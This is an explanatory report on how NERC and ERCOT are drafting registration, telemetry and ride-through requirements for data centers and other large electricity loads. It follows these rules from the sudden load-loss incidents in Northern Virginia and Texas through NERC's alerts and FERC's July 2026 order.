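# Registration and telemetry requirements for large electricity loads from NERC and ERCOT

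## The power grid, its regulators and its large customers before 2024

Data centers and other large electricity users in North America are becoming subject to rules that once applied only to the companies that generate, carry and deliver power. Two organizations write most of the new rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory reliability standards for the interconnected grids of the United States and much of Canada. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates a separate grid that serves about 90% of Texas's electricity demand. Since 2024, both have drafted requirements for data centers to identify themselves, disclose their equipment, send live measurements and stay connected through short electrical disturbances. As of early December 2026, the Texas rule on staying connected is in force, while NERC's standards await approval by the Federal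 Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US agency that supervises NERC.

### Megawatts, voltage and frequency

A megawatt (MW), or a million watts, measures the rate at which a site uses electricity. A site that draws 100 MW for an hour uses 100 megawatt-hours of energy. Engineers call a customer's demand, and often the customer, a load. Engineers from ERCOT, equipment makers and a national laboratory expect most load growth over the next five years to come from sites of 500 to 1,500 MW, according to *Large Loads*, their study for the Energy Systems Integration Group (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026). For comparison, the average US nuclear reactor can generate a little over 1,000 MW.

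Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a wire. Power equals voltage times current (P = V × I), ignoring a correction for alternating current, while the heat lost in a line grows with the square of the current (I² × R, where R is the line's resistance). Doubling the voltage halves the current needed for a given amount of power and cuts the loss to a quarter. FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024) explains that transformers therefore raise the voltage of power plants' output from 10,000–25,000 volts to between 100,000 and 765,000 volts for long-distance transmission, and other transformers lower it again near customers. The high-voltage lines, and the generators and control systems that keep them working, form the Bulk-Power System. The lower-voltage lines that serve homes and most businesses are local distribution.

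The current alternates 60 times a second, a frequency of 60 hertz, and all the conventional generators on one interconnected grid turn in step with it. Since the grid can store little electricity, generation has to match demand from second to second. The generators speed up when generation exceeds demand and slow down when it falls short, and the frequency changes with them. The momentum of the spinning machines resists the change at first, and devices called governors then adjust the force on each turbine within a fraction of a second. A mismatch anywhere affects the whole grid. The sudden loss of a large power plant in Kentucky can lower the frequency from Miami to Toronto, and a sudden drop in demand raises it. One such drop occurred in July 2026, when roughly 3,000 MW of data center load left the grid in Northern Virginia, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Risk*. Large frequency deviations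 can damage turbine blades, and at very low frequencies automatic equipment cuts off blocks of customers to prevent a general collapse.

A fault is a short circuit, usually caused by lightning or by a tree or animal touching a line. While it lasts, the voltage sags across the surrounding area. Protective relays detect the abnormal current and open circuit breakers to isolate the line, typically within a tenth of a second. This is called clearing the fault. After a short delay, the relays often reconnect the line in case the cause was temporary. If the fault is still there, the voltage sags again and the breakers reopen. Customers elsewhere may see their lights flicker or may notice nothing.

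In planning for such events, operators have long focused mainly on the loss of supply. Under the N-1 criterion, the grid must always be able to survive the failure of its most important generator or line, and operators then have at most 30 minutes to prepare for the next failure. They paid much less attention to sudden losses of demand. NERC's *Assessment of Gaps in Existing Practices, Requirements, and Reliability Standards* (2026), a white paper by an industry working group, notes that the frequency response standard requires operators to report their largest credible loss of generation. It identifies the lack of a regular analysis of the largest credible loss of load as a gap.

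### How a data center draws power, and why it may stop

A large data center draws power from the transmission system. A transformer lowers the voltage to around 11,000–15,000 volts for distribution around the site, and the backup generators connect at this level. Further transformers lower it to about 400 volts. In the conventional design, the power then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which contains batteries, to the server racks, where power supply units convert it to low-voltage direct current for the chips.

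Cooling and lighting also use power. Engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness, the facility's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Meier and colleagues cite an industry average of about 1.56 and a figure of 1.09 for Google's own sites. At those ratios, a facility averaging 100 MW would have about 64 MW or 92 MW for computing, so a power reading at the site boundary is only a rough measure of the computing done inside.

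Much of the behavior that worries grid operators comes from the UPS. In the most common type, a rectifier turns the incoming alternating current into direct current, and an inverter turns it back into clean alternating current for the servers. A battery connects to the link between the two. Servers draw constant power, so the current has to rise when the voltage falls. At 70% of normal voltage, the rectifier needs 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times its usual current. If that exceeds the rectifier's limit, the rectifier shuts down and the battery takes over, which keeps the servers running but removes their load from the grid.

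What happens next depends on how long the disturbance lasts. At the largest sites, a UPS can power the servers for one or two minutes, during which the facility can return to the grid within seconds. Once the site has switched to its backup generators, returning takes far longer because the generators usually have a minimum running time of 20 to 30 minutes. Sites that mainly train AI models often have no UPS for their servers. A training run saves its state at intervals, and Meier and colleagues explain that losing the work done since the last save costs less than the batteries would. Without a backup supply, the power supply units typically disconnect when the voltage moves outside their tolerance.

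That tolerance usually follows the Information Technology Industry Council (ITIC) curve, which shows how far the voltage may depart from normal, and for how long, before equipment may shut down or suffer damage. The curve is meant to protect computers, not to keep a large site on the grid through an ordinary fault. It is also an imperfect guide to how a whole data center will respond, because a UPS upstream of the servers has its own settings, and data centers and their suppliers often keep exact specifications confidential.

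Utilities historically had no need to share their relay and reclosing settings with the people who program a customer's UPS. NERC found that the two sets of protection therefore operate independently. A fault that the utility clears as intended can still trigger the customer's protection equipment.

### Who runs the grid

Several organizations run the Bulk-Power System, and a new data center deals with most of them, directly or through its utility. The transmission owner, usually a utility, owns the lines and substations and sets the technical conditions for connecting to them. Transmission planners and planning coordinators study whether the grid can carry the new load and what reinforcement it needs. Once the site is running, a transmission operator monitors the local network in real time and keeps voltages and power flows within limits. A balancing authority matches generation to demand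 across its area. A reliability coordinator monitors a wide region and has the authority to direct the other operators in an emergency. FERC counts about 174 transmission operators and 101 balancing authorities in the United States. One company may hold several of these roles, and ERCOT is the sole balancing authority and reliability coordinator for its grid.

### Section 215 of the Federal Power Act

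Until 2007, the US power industry's reliability rules were voluntary. Utilities set up NERC's predecessor after a blackout in the Northeast in 1965 and relied on mutual self-interest for compliance. In August 2003, a failure that began with overgrown trees in Ohio cut power to an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Congress responded in 2005 by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act. FERC certified NERC under the new section in 2006, and the first 83 mandatory standards took effect in June 2007.

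Federal law divides the work of setting reliability standards between NERC, an expert body, and FERC, a government agency. NERC drafts a standard, usually through a team of industry volunteers, and puts it to a ballot that requires a two-thirds majority of weighted votes. NERC's board adopts or rejects the result, and FERC then approves it or sends it back. FERC cannot write or amend a standard itself, but it can order NERC to produce one on a given subject by a given date. It did so in July 2026, when *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) gave NERC until December 31 to file its first standards for data centers and similar loads. Changes to NERC's own rules, including the criteria for registration, also need FERC's approval.

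NERC and its regional bodies register organizations in a compliance registry under functional categories such as transmission operator or generator owner, and each approved standard applies to the categories listed in it. Organizations on the registry, called registered entities, are subject to audits and penalties. *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026) gives the current maximum penalty as $1,584,648 per violation per day. NERC is a private non-profit corporation, and a note in the U.S. Code states that neither it nor its regional bodies are US government agencies.

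Section 215 covers all "users, owners and operators" of the Bulk-Power System. "Users" could include a factory or data center that takes power directly from the transmission grid, but NERC's registration criteria did not cover such customers. National Law Review's *Could Data Centers Become the Next NERC-Regulated Entities?* (2026) describes load as traditionally an input to the reliability framework, with the legal duties falling on those who plan and run the grid. Registering data centers therefore requires new registration categories, which NERC can propose without a new act of Congress. Section 215 excludes facilities used in local distribution and does not let FERC or NERC order the construction of new lines or power plants.

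### How Texas differs

ERCOT's grid lies within Texas and has only a few small direct-current links to neighboring grids. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT), rather than FERC, regulates its wholesale market, according to Texas RE. ERCOT and the PUCT also set the rules for connecting to the grid and operating on it. Congress made no exception for Texas on reliability, however, so section 215 applies there too.

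The Texas Reliability Entity (Texas RE), a non-profit corporation independent of ERCOT, enforces NERC's standards in the region. It is one of six regional entities to which NERC delegates this work, under an agreement that NERC and Texas RE renewed from January 2026. Texas RE once monitored compliance with the state's own reliability rules as well, but the PUCT decided to end that contract in 2020 (Kleckner, 2020, *PUC Cancels Texas RE as ERCOT's Reliability Monitor*), and Texas RE now monitors compliance only with NERC's standards. A data center near Dallas may therefore face federal and state obligations on the same subject, enforced by different bodies.

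The documents that carry these obligations differ a good deal in force:

| Instrument | Who issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| NERC reliability standard | NERC drafts it and FERC approves it | Mandatory for registered entities in the categories it names, with financial penalties |
| NERC alert | NERC, at one of three levels: advisory, recommendation or essential action | Goes to registered entities, which must report back on the two higher levels; the actions it calls for do not have the legal status of a standard |
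| NERC reliability guideline | NERC's technical committees | Voluntary advice |
| ERCOT rule | ERCOT and its stakeholders draft it and the PUCT approves it | Mandatory in the ERCOT region for the companies and sites it covers |

NERC has used all three of its instruments for large loads. It issued two alerts, a recommendation in September 2025 and an essential action in May 2026. Its working group also published a guideline in May 2026, which Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* describes as voluntary, near-term direction. Neither the alerts nor the guideline could impose a duty on a data center that was not registered with NERC.

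### What operators knew about their largest customers

Before 2024 a utility's information about a large customer came mainly from the billing meter and the connection agreement, which set out the expected maximum demand and the technical conditions of service. Often the utility also had a live measurement of the total power flowing through the substation that supplied the site. Two NERC standards applied to the connection process. FAC-001 requires transmission owners to publish connection requirements, including those for end users, and FAC-002 requires planners to study a new load's effect on the grid. Both put the duty on the utility side. A utility could still ask for a great deal by contract, and some went further than others. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, assessed how large customers' equipment would cope with voltage dips.

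Information about large loads had large gaps. According to NERC, planners reviewed a site's design but had no set process for checking what the owner built. A later change to hardware or software could alter the site's electrical behavior without prompting a new study. The developer might not know who would use the computers until late in the process, and data center operators were reluctant to share detailed consumption patterns because these could reveal their internal workloads. NERC once registered load-serving entities, the companies that supply power to end customers, and required demand data from them, but it dropped that category about ten years ago.

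A balancing authority's operators might not be able to see an individual site's demand. If several data centers switch to backup power after a fault, the frequency rises, and the operator, not knowing when they will return, tells power plants to reduce their output. If the data centers then reconnect, demand exceeds supply and the frequency falls. NERC's working group describes this sequence as a risk, though it was also arguing for a change in policy, since its first recommendation was to register some type of large-load entity. It acknowledges that many utilities had begun to close the gaps by the time it published. Its main finding, which can be confirmed from the standards, is that a company did not have to register with NERC because it consumed power, however much it used.

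The rules that NERC and ERCOT have drafted since then contain five kinds of duty:

- to register, or in Texas to identify the site to the utility and ERCOT as a large load;
- to disclose what equipment the site contains and what it is for;
- to send telemetry, meaning automatic and continuous measurements, and to act on operators' instructions;
- to record disturbances in detail, so that engineers can reconstruct them afterwards;
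- to ride through short dips and rises in voltage or frequency, staying connected and resuming normal consumption.

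## The sudden load losses and NERC's alerts

NERC and ERCOT drafted these requirements after a series of incidents in which large customers disconnected from the grid at the same time. Typically, a routine fault triggered the customers' own protection systems, which cut hundreds or thousands of megawatts of demand within seconds.

### Northern Virginia, July 10, 2024

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester, a device that diverts surges to the ground, failed on a 230,000-volt line in Northern Virginia and left a permanent short circuit. NERC's January 2025 incident review, *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, reports that the line's controls allowed three attempts to reconnect it. On the first, the breakers at both ends closed together. On the second and third, one end closed about five seconds before the other. Because the short circuit was still there,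 every closure caused another dip in voltage.

| Dip | Seconds after the first | Duration (milliseconds) | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 | Arrester fails |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 | Both ends reclose |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 | End A recloses |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 | End B recloses |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 | End A recloses again |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 | End B recloses again |

During the faults, voltage in the area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal (0.25 to 0.40 per unit). The grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all of it from data centers. Utility equipment did not disconnect any of this load.

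NERC asked the data centers' owners what had happened. Sites with battery-based backup normally return to the grid once the voltage recovers. Some sites instead use a rotary system, in which a flywheel keeps a generator turning while a diesel engine starts, and staff typically have to switch these sites back by hand. The owners also described a control scheme that counts voltage dips. After a set number, typically three within one minute, it moves the site to backup power until someone reconnects it manually.

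The first three voltage dips in Virginia came within 16 seconds. At the third, about 1,260 MW of load disconnected from the grid and did not return for hours. NERC attributes most of the loss to how the line's reclosing interacted with the data centers' counters.

A data center risks far more by letting its servers fail than by switching to backup power early, so the counters made sense to the people who set them. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), a POWER Magazine commentary by the Amazon Web Services engineer Shalin Savalia, blames the lack of coordination between the utility's protection and the customers'. It adds that the industry copied its designs from campus to campus, so thousands of nearly identical devices respond to a dip in the same way.

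No single site accounted for much of the loss. In *Data Center Event*, a NERC presentation to an ERCOT task force, Bauer (2025) counted about 60 data center load points at 25 to 30 substations, each of which lost between 2 and 85 MW. A study of any one of them would have shown little risk to the wider grid.

The frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage reached 1.07 per unit, and operators brought it down by disconnecting capacitor banks, which raise the local voltage. NERC judged that neither rise threatened reliability, but it was concerned that the next loss could be larger.

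### Crypto mines and other loads in Texas

ERCOT had seen smaller losses for several years. Between November 2020 and March 2023, one industrial site on the Texas coast cut its demand eight times after nearby faults, according to ERCOT (2024). The grid frequency reached about 60.11 hertz and took seven minutes to recover. New settings for the electronic drives that control the site's motors, and changes to its internal systems, improved the site's performance in 2024, so some of these losses can be avoided without rebuilding a site.

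Crypto mines became the main source of such events in late 2023. Mark Lauby, NERC's chief engineer, told a FERC meeting that ERCOT had recorded 25 of them from November 2023 through January 2025, each of 100 to 400 MW (Utility Dive). NERC published an incident review of these reductions in January 2026. Wharton (2026) summarizes it for the grid operator PJM in *NERC Lessons Learned / Incident Reviews* and reports 26 events that reduced consumption by 17% to 95%. Miners disconnected when the voltage fell to about 0.7 per unit.

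Crypto mines usually have neither a UPS nor backup generators, so their computers stop when the voltage dips. *NERC Releases Incident Reports Highlighting Lessons Learned* (Davies, 2026) describes several ways this happens. Power supplies draw extra current at low voltage, which can overload circuits and trip local protection. A dip on only one of the three phases unbalances the currents, and a relay that detects the imbalance may disconnect the whole site. Some cooling equipment was set to trip at 0.96 per unit, a dip of just 4%. Restarting takes from a few minutes to much longer, since the machines have to boot, load the mining software and bring the cooling back to normal. This gradual return is easier for the grid to absorb than a sudden one.

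Planners' models also understated the losses. Most faults affect one phase, while common planning models use positive-sequence voltage, which combines all three. If one phase falls to half its normal voltage and the other two stay normal, the positive-sequence voltage is (0.5 + 1 + 1) / 3, or about 0.83 of normal. ERCOT (2024) found that dips as shallow as 0.85 by this measure had caused larger load reductions than the models showed, probably because the faulted phase had fallen to about 0.5. It saw a high potential for losses above 1,000 MW in Far West Texas, where about 1,950 MW of large loads were already operating and about 3,500 MW more had been approved or were in planning review.

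The Texas record may not apply to data centers. According to an article for the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), all the loads in the events it covers were crypto mines. At the time, ERCOT had not identified any large traditional data center reducing its demand because of a voltage dip. Data centers in Virginia had done so, but most of that loss came from counting schemes that the Texas accounts do not mention. AI training sites without a UPS may respond more like crypto mines than like the Virginia data centers. ERCOT has since become concerned about data centers too. In 2026 it reported that four clusters of large electronic loads had failed a test of their response to routine voltage disturbances, according to Texas Scorecard's *Test Failures Show How Data Centers Could Destabilize the Texas Power Grid*.

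### Dominion's territory, July 22, 2026

Northern Virginia is in the service area of the utility Dominion Energy, within the grid that PJM operates across all or part of 13 states. The area had a second large load loss on February 17, 2025. PJM puts it at about 1,500 MW, while Lauby had put it at about 1,800 MW. The third loss was the largest in PJM's history.

At 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, a conductor pulled out of its metal sleeve on a 230,000-volt line. Dominion's preliminary findings, included in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), trace the failure to overheating from improperly tightened bolts. Each time the line reclosed, the protection cleared the fault within two or three cycles (at most 50 milliseconds). Twenty-four seconds after the line first opened, Dominion logged a loss of 2,970 MW of load, and about a minute later it logged a loss of another 1,099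 MW. The first loss had raised the voltage, and PJM attributes the second to data centers disconnecting because of the high voltage.

The breakers closed again 16, 21, 76 and 81 seconds after the line first opened, within about a second of the intervals in 2024. A site that counted three dips in a minute would have switched to backup power before the first recorded loss. But the preliminary findings include nothing about counting schemes, and Wharton says only that the cause was probably how the sites respond to low and high voltage. The load came back within 30 minutes, much sooner than in 2024.

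PJM's surplus generation reached 3,928 MW, and the frequency rose to 60.092 hertz. PJM's exports to neighboring grids jumped from 2,119 to 5,304 MW in half a minute. PJM brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, and the standard allows 30. Capacitor banks disconnected automatically or on operators' commands, and operators switched on reactors to lower the voltage. PJM reported no significant effect on reliability.

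Estimates of the total loss vary. The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, Dominion's demand fell by 3,869 MW between two readings, and demand across PJM fell by 3,779 MW. Texas RE's figure of roughly 3,000 MW is close to the first wave alone. PJM's and Dominion's figures agree well enough to establish the scale, but they are based on changes in demand across a whole area, not on the sum of meter readings at individual data centers.

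Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, compared the problem with that of wind and solar plants, which had disconnected during minor disturbances because of their inverter settings. PJM and its stakeholders adopted voluntary guidelines for those plants in 2019, and Savalia notes that such plants eventually came under mandatory standards. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals on computational loads to FERC in November 2026.

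### Why a loss of demand can be as dangerous as a loss of generation

NERC has likened the 2024 loss of 1,500 MW of load to a large nuclear plant suddenly starting up, according to Energy-Storage.news' *NERC report says BESS in ERCOT can improve primary frequency response*. Other generators have to reduce their output immediately, but some may already be running at the lowest level they can sustain and cannot reduce it further.

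The same loss has a larger effect on a smaller grid. The Virginia data centers draw on the Eastern Interconnection, which covers most of the continent east of the Rocky Mountains. The loss of about 3,800 MW there raised the frequency by 0.092 hertz. In Texas, the loss of a single industrial customer's load had raised the frequency by 0.11 hertz. ERCOT therefore has less margin for an event as large as the one in July 2026.

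High voltage can also spread a disturbance. Lines that carry less power need less voltage support, but the capacitor banks that provided it stay connected until operators or automatic controls switch them off. Until then, the voltage may rise far enough to damage equipment or disconnect more customers, as happened in the second wave in Virginia.

Reconnection can also cause trouble if the load returns faster than generators can increase their output. NERC reported no significant problem with reconnection in 2024 but recommended that operating agreements limit how fast large loads come back.

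AI training adds a risk that does not depend on a fault. Thousands of chips compute in step and then pause to exchange results, so a site's demand can rise and fall repeatedly. Groups of generators in distant regions swing against each other at natural frequencies through the lines between them. A load that pulses at a similar rate can add energy to each swing and make it larger. Faster pulses can interact with the turbine and generator of a single power plant and twist the shaft that connects them.

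Thomas's *Large Load Task Force Interconnection Process* lists highly cyclic load, such as AI training, among the reasons to run more detailed simulations before connecting a site. ESIG's *Integrating Large Loads Performance Requirements* recommends limits on such cycling. There is less public evidence on oscillations than on load losses. NERC reports in its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) that it has observed significant oscillations that occur within seconds, but gives no location, date or size.

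### What the measurements could not show

Utilities' instruments recorded the faults, voltage, frequency and change in total demand, which are good evidence of when load disconnected and roughly how much. The reasons are less certain because they are inferred from the timing and from what the owners later told investigators. For July 2024, the timing fits the owners' accounts well, since the largest drop coincided with the third dip. NERC's review does not report how many of the roughly 60 load points had counters, what settings each used, or how much of the loss came from rotary backup systems.

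ERCOT knew even less about some of its events. On December 29, 2023, two crypto mines in Far West Texas dropped from 72.7 and 73.1 MW to zero, and ERCOT (2025) lists the fault type and clearing time as unknown. Large loads were not registered as participants in ERCOT's market, so ERCOT had to send them requests for information. The ESIG article describes ERCOT's means of analyzing the events as limited.

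A measurement at the substation also cannot show which device inside a site acted first. In July 2026, Dominion found that one data center had fed current back into the fault during the event, but its preliminary findings do not explain how. The published accounts do not cover what kind of computing the sites were doing or whether the dips interrupted any of it. These gaps also affect planning. Savalia reports that ERCOT tells planners who doubt a site's settings to assume that the site disconnects when the voltage stays below 0.75 per unit for 20 milliseconds and does not recover during the simulation.

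### The Level 2 alert of September 2025

NERC issues three levels of alert. A Level 1 advisory only provides information, while a Level 2 recommendation proposes specific actions. A Level 3 essential action sets out steps that NERC considers essential to reliability, and NERC's board must approve it.

NERC's *Large Load Interconnection, Study, Commissioning, and Operations* (2025), a Level 2 alert issued on September 9, covered all kinds of large load, including factories and hydrogen plants, and went to eight categories of registered entity. NERC recommended that transmission owners set design and performance criteria for large loads and require high-speed recorders at the loads' sites. It also recommended that planners build accurate models and use them to study how much load the grid could lose in a fault. The other recommendations covered testing new sites, communicating with them in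 operation and including them in demand forecasts.

Recipients had until January 28, 2026 to answer. The alert contained 105 numbered questions, divided by role, and transmission owners and distribution companies had to answer 44 of them. Those with large loads, or expecting them by the end of 2027, also had to submit a list of sites and any computer models they held. If a company had no size threshold of its own, NERC asked it to list sites of 20 MW or more.

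NERC published the aggregated results in March 2026. Felter's *Large Loads Continue to Reshape Power Grid Planning and Operations* summarizes them for the Midwest Reliability Organization (MRO), one of NERC's regional entities. Utilities and operators generally had no direct communication with the owners of large loads, which made it harder to get modeling data or investigate disturbances. They had few recordings of how large loads behaved during disturbances, their studies were inadequate, and their connection agreements often lacked performance criteria. According to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026), many had no process for coordinating protection settings, and many said they were waiting for or working with another organization, usually their regional grid operator.

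The companies described their own practices, and NERC did not audit their answers. Some of the companies had no large loads and so had little reason to have such procedures. Still, a utility has little to gain by telling its regulator that it lacks a process, so the admissions are credible. NERC concluded that the industry generally lacked sufficient methods for dealing with computational loads.

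### The Level 3 alert of May 2026

NERC's board voted on April 16, 2026 to issue a Level 3 alert, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026) describes as a rare step. NERC wanted the alert in place while it drafted registration criteria and standards, a process that FERC put on a deadline in July. It issued NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) on May 4. The alert was narrower than its predecessor, covering only computational loads and going to six categories of planner, owner and operator. The seven essential actions were:

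1. Planners should list the data they need to model computational loads, and transmission owners should include the list in their connection requirements.
2. Planners should study how much load an area can take before voltage or frequency becomes unstable, and identify the faults that could cause serious losses of computational load.
3. Planning coordinators should expand the list of changes that trigger a new study to include growth in a site's load, new equipment or settings, and conversion to a different use, such as from crypto mining to AI training.
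4. Transmission owners should establish a process for testing new sites before and after they connect. Where possible, the tests should include full load, no load, and voltages 10% above and below normal, with the computers running.
5. Planners should obtain sites' protection settings and work with transmission owners to prevent losses of load after ordinary faults.
6. Transmission owners should install fault recorders at computational loads, or obtain access to existing ones, and share the data with planners, reliability coordinators and NERC.
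7. Operators should set up direct communication with the sites and send them instructions when needed to prevent an emergency.

In the fifth action, NERC excluded customer-initiated reductions from the losses that planners should eliminate, even though the Virginia losses were of this kind. For those reductions, it recommended that transmission owners work with customers "where possible" to improve their equipment's response.

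Recipients had to acknowledge the alert by May 11 and, by August 3, answer those of its 33 questions that applied to them. Everyone had to answer the first nine. In seven of these, recipients rated the effort each action would take as low, significant or "cumbersome". The other two covered outside coordination and left room for comments. The remaining 24 were for companies in particular roles, which had to say whether they already took the action, whether and when they planned to, and if they had no plans, why not.

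The text of the alert states that it "does not create a mandatory obligation to take the Essential Actions" and that recipients will face no penalty for failing to implement them. A company could still face a penalty if its failure to act also violated an existing reliability standard. Only the acknowledgment and the report were compulsory, but several accounts wrongly present the actions as compulsory too. NERC's own July update says that registered entities "must implement" them, MRO's *NERC to Host FAQ Webinar on Level 3 Computational Load Alert Requirements* (2026) describes them as a requirement, and a headline in Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability* says NERC is mandating action. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) explains that NERC directed the alert at entities already on its registry.

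No summary of the August responses appears to be public as of early December 2026. NERC's rules require it to give FERC an anonymized report on the answers from US companies, and it published the Level 2 results about two months after that deadline. The answers should show how many utilities have adopted or plan to adopt each action, but they will reveal little about how data centers behave during faults, because NERC did not ask for recordings or a count of load losses.

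### The May 2026 guideline

NERC published its reliability guideline, *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026), on May 1, three days before the Level 3 alert. Unlike the alerts, it makes recommendations to large-load owners and equipment manufacturers as well as to utilities and grid operators. Its topics include power quality monitoring, changes to facility design, and physical and cyber security. The guideline is voluntary, but NERC strongly urged all of these companies to follow it.

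## Registration of data centers with NERC

NERC's alerts could not bind data centers because its registration criteria had no category for them. In April 2026, NERC began drafting criteria that would cover most large data centers. The two drafts so far differ widely in whom they would register.

### What registration involves

Registration makes a particular legal entity responsible for complying with the reliability standards. NERC adds a company that meets the criteria to the compliance registry, under one or more functions, after the company applies or a regional entity identifies it. A company that believes it does not belong on the registry can appeal to NERC and then to FERC.

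The registry is public and lists each company's name, identification number, region and functions, but not the location or size of its facilities. Owners of wind and solar farms often register through a subsidiary created for a single project. If data center developers do the same, the registered name may reveal little about the parent company and nothing about who uses the computers.

A registered company faces audits and financial penalties, and it has to keep evidence of its compliance and report its own violations. FERC can enforce the standards directly or through NERC. *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers*, by the law firm Steptoe, warns data center and crypto mine developers of "substantial" enforcement risk from FERC. Steptoe is writing for potential clients, but these companies have never faced a comparable risk before.

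NERC developed the registration criteria and the first standards for data centers at the same time. Registration creates almost no obligations unless standards apply to the registered company, and those standards bind no one if the category they cover has no members.

### From the gap white paper to the first draft

NERC set up a task force on large loads in 2024, which later became the Large Loads Working Group. In October 2025, the US Secretary of Energy directed FERC to consider new rules for connecting large loads to the transmission system. NERC supported prompt action in its comments that November, but its own plan still listed registration as a subject for analysis. The compliance consultancy Certrec's summary of those comments describes a timeline running through 2028.

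In early 2026, the working group's white paper on gaps in the standards recommended registering large-load entities, and the summary of answers to the Level 2 alert showed that utilities had often not filled those gaps by contract. NERC moved faster after the two documents appeared, and NERC (2026) cited them as grounds for the new categories. The main alternative was to leave the legal duties with utilities and have them pass requirements on to their customers, which is how the Level 3 alert works. Registration lets NERC and FERC enforce a requirement directly against the company that controls the equipment.

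On March 18, NERC's Standards Committee appointed a team to draft the standards, according to the American Public Power Association (2026), which represents publicly owned utilities. Two days later, NERC's president, James Robb, told FERC that NERC would file the first standards and the registration criteria by the end of the year.

NERC published its first draft of the criteria on April 1, proposing a single category, the Computational Load Entity, for sites of at least 20 MW connected at 60,000 volts or more. According to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026), a site also had to contain more than 1 MW of information technology load. On that reading, a 20 MW factory with a 2 MW server room would have had to register. But in June NERC summarized the threshold as 20 MW of "aggregated computational load", which would have excluded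 the factory.

NERC had recently used similar figures when it extended registration to smaller solar, wind and battery plants. The thresholds for those plants were 20 megavolt-amperes (a unit close to the megawatt) and 60,000 volts, according to Steptoe's *NERC Proposes Which Reliability Standards Will Initially Be Applicable to Non-BES IBRs*. Changes to the standards lagged behind registration. FERC approved the new registration criteria in June 2024, but NERC did not ask it to approve matching definitions for the standards until August 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Advances Inverter-Based Resource Registration With FERC Petition* (2025).

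### FERC's order of July 16, 2026

FERC made NERC's timetable for computational loads binding while NERC was still revising the first draft. FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026), issued in docket RD26-7-000, contains three directives:

- By December 31, 2026, NERC must file one or more standards on integrating computational loads, with any definitions they need.
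- NERC must revise its Rules of Procedure, including the registration criteria, so that it can register computational load entities. FERC "expects" these revisions by the same date.
- By March 1, 2027, NERC must file a work plan for a second phase of standards.

FERC relied on section 215(d)(5) of the Federal Power Act for the standards and on section 215(f), which covers NERC's own rules, for the registration criteria. It supported the work NERC had already done but wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". Wilson and colleagues point out that the order does not itself impose any requirements on data centers. FERC also left NERC to decide the size threshold and who should register.

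The order defines computational load as power demand from IT equipment such as servers, storage and networking hardware, a definition taken from NERC's proposal for the standards project. Read literally, this definition excludes cooling, which can account for a large part of a data center's consumption. NERC's next draft avoided the problem by defining a type of site and counting all of the load there.

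### The August draft

NERC published revised criteria on August 19, 2026, and took comments for 30 days. According to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026), the main changes replace one category with two and raise both thresholds.

| | April 1 draft | August 19 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who registers | Computational Load Entity | Computational Load Owner and Computational Load Operator |
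| Minimum size | 20 MW | 50 MW |
| Minimum voltage | 60,000 volts | 100,000 volts |
| Computing test | More than 1 MW of IT load | Site primarily contains IT infrastructure |
| Comments due | May 15 | September 18 |

Thomas Brinckman of the Houston utility CenterPoint Energy reproduced the new draft definitions for a Texas RE forum in *NERC Computational Load Standards* (Brinckman, 2026). Under the draft, a Computational Load Site consists of "one or more buildings, structures, or installations at a single location". It must be a place that receives its power through equipment connected to the Bulk-Power System and "[p]rimarily contains information technology infrastructure". The infrastructure may be for running and delivering software, "artificial intelligence training, deployment, and delivery", mining cryptocurrency, or other computing at a data center.

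The mention of AI training makes clear that training sites are covered, but it does not give them a separate status. Sites that train AI models, host company email or mine bitcoin would all appear on the registry under the same two categories.

The Computational Load Owner "owns and maintains" the site, and the Computational Load Operator operates it. Either must register if the site's "total connected Load" is at least 50 MW and it is supplied through equipment connected at 100,000 volts or more, "from one or more points of connection". Engineers often use "connected load" to mean the combined rating of all the equipment at a site, which is usually higher than the most the site draws at once. If NERC uses the term this way, the owner or operator of a data center that never draws more than 45 MW could still have to register.

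### How much load the threshold covers

Brinckman also presents the figures behind NERC's choice of 50 MW. NERC counted 41,827 MW of active data center load and expected another 37,675 MW by the end of 2027, for a total of 79,502 MW. Criteria of 50 MW and 100,000 volts would cover 68,228 MW, or 86%. Raising the minimum to 75 MW, the size at which Texas classes a customer as a large load, would reduce coverage by 4,268 MW to 63,960 MW, or 80%.

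These figures come from responses to NERC's alerts and from Aterio's commercial database of US data centers. They are reasonable evidence that a 50 MW threshold covers most of the load, but nearly half of the total is a forecast. New data centers tend to be larger than existing ones, so if many open late, the share covered at the end of 2027 will probably be below 86%. The count may also miss some of the smallest sites because of the Level 2 alert's default cutoff of 20 MW.

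The percentages also measure megawatts rather than sites or companies, so they do not show how many more companies would have to register at 50 MW than at 75 MW. That number matters for judging whether the extra coverage is worth the cost.

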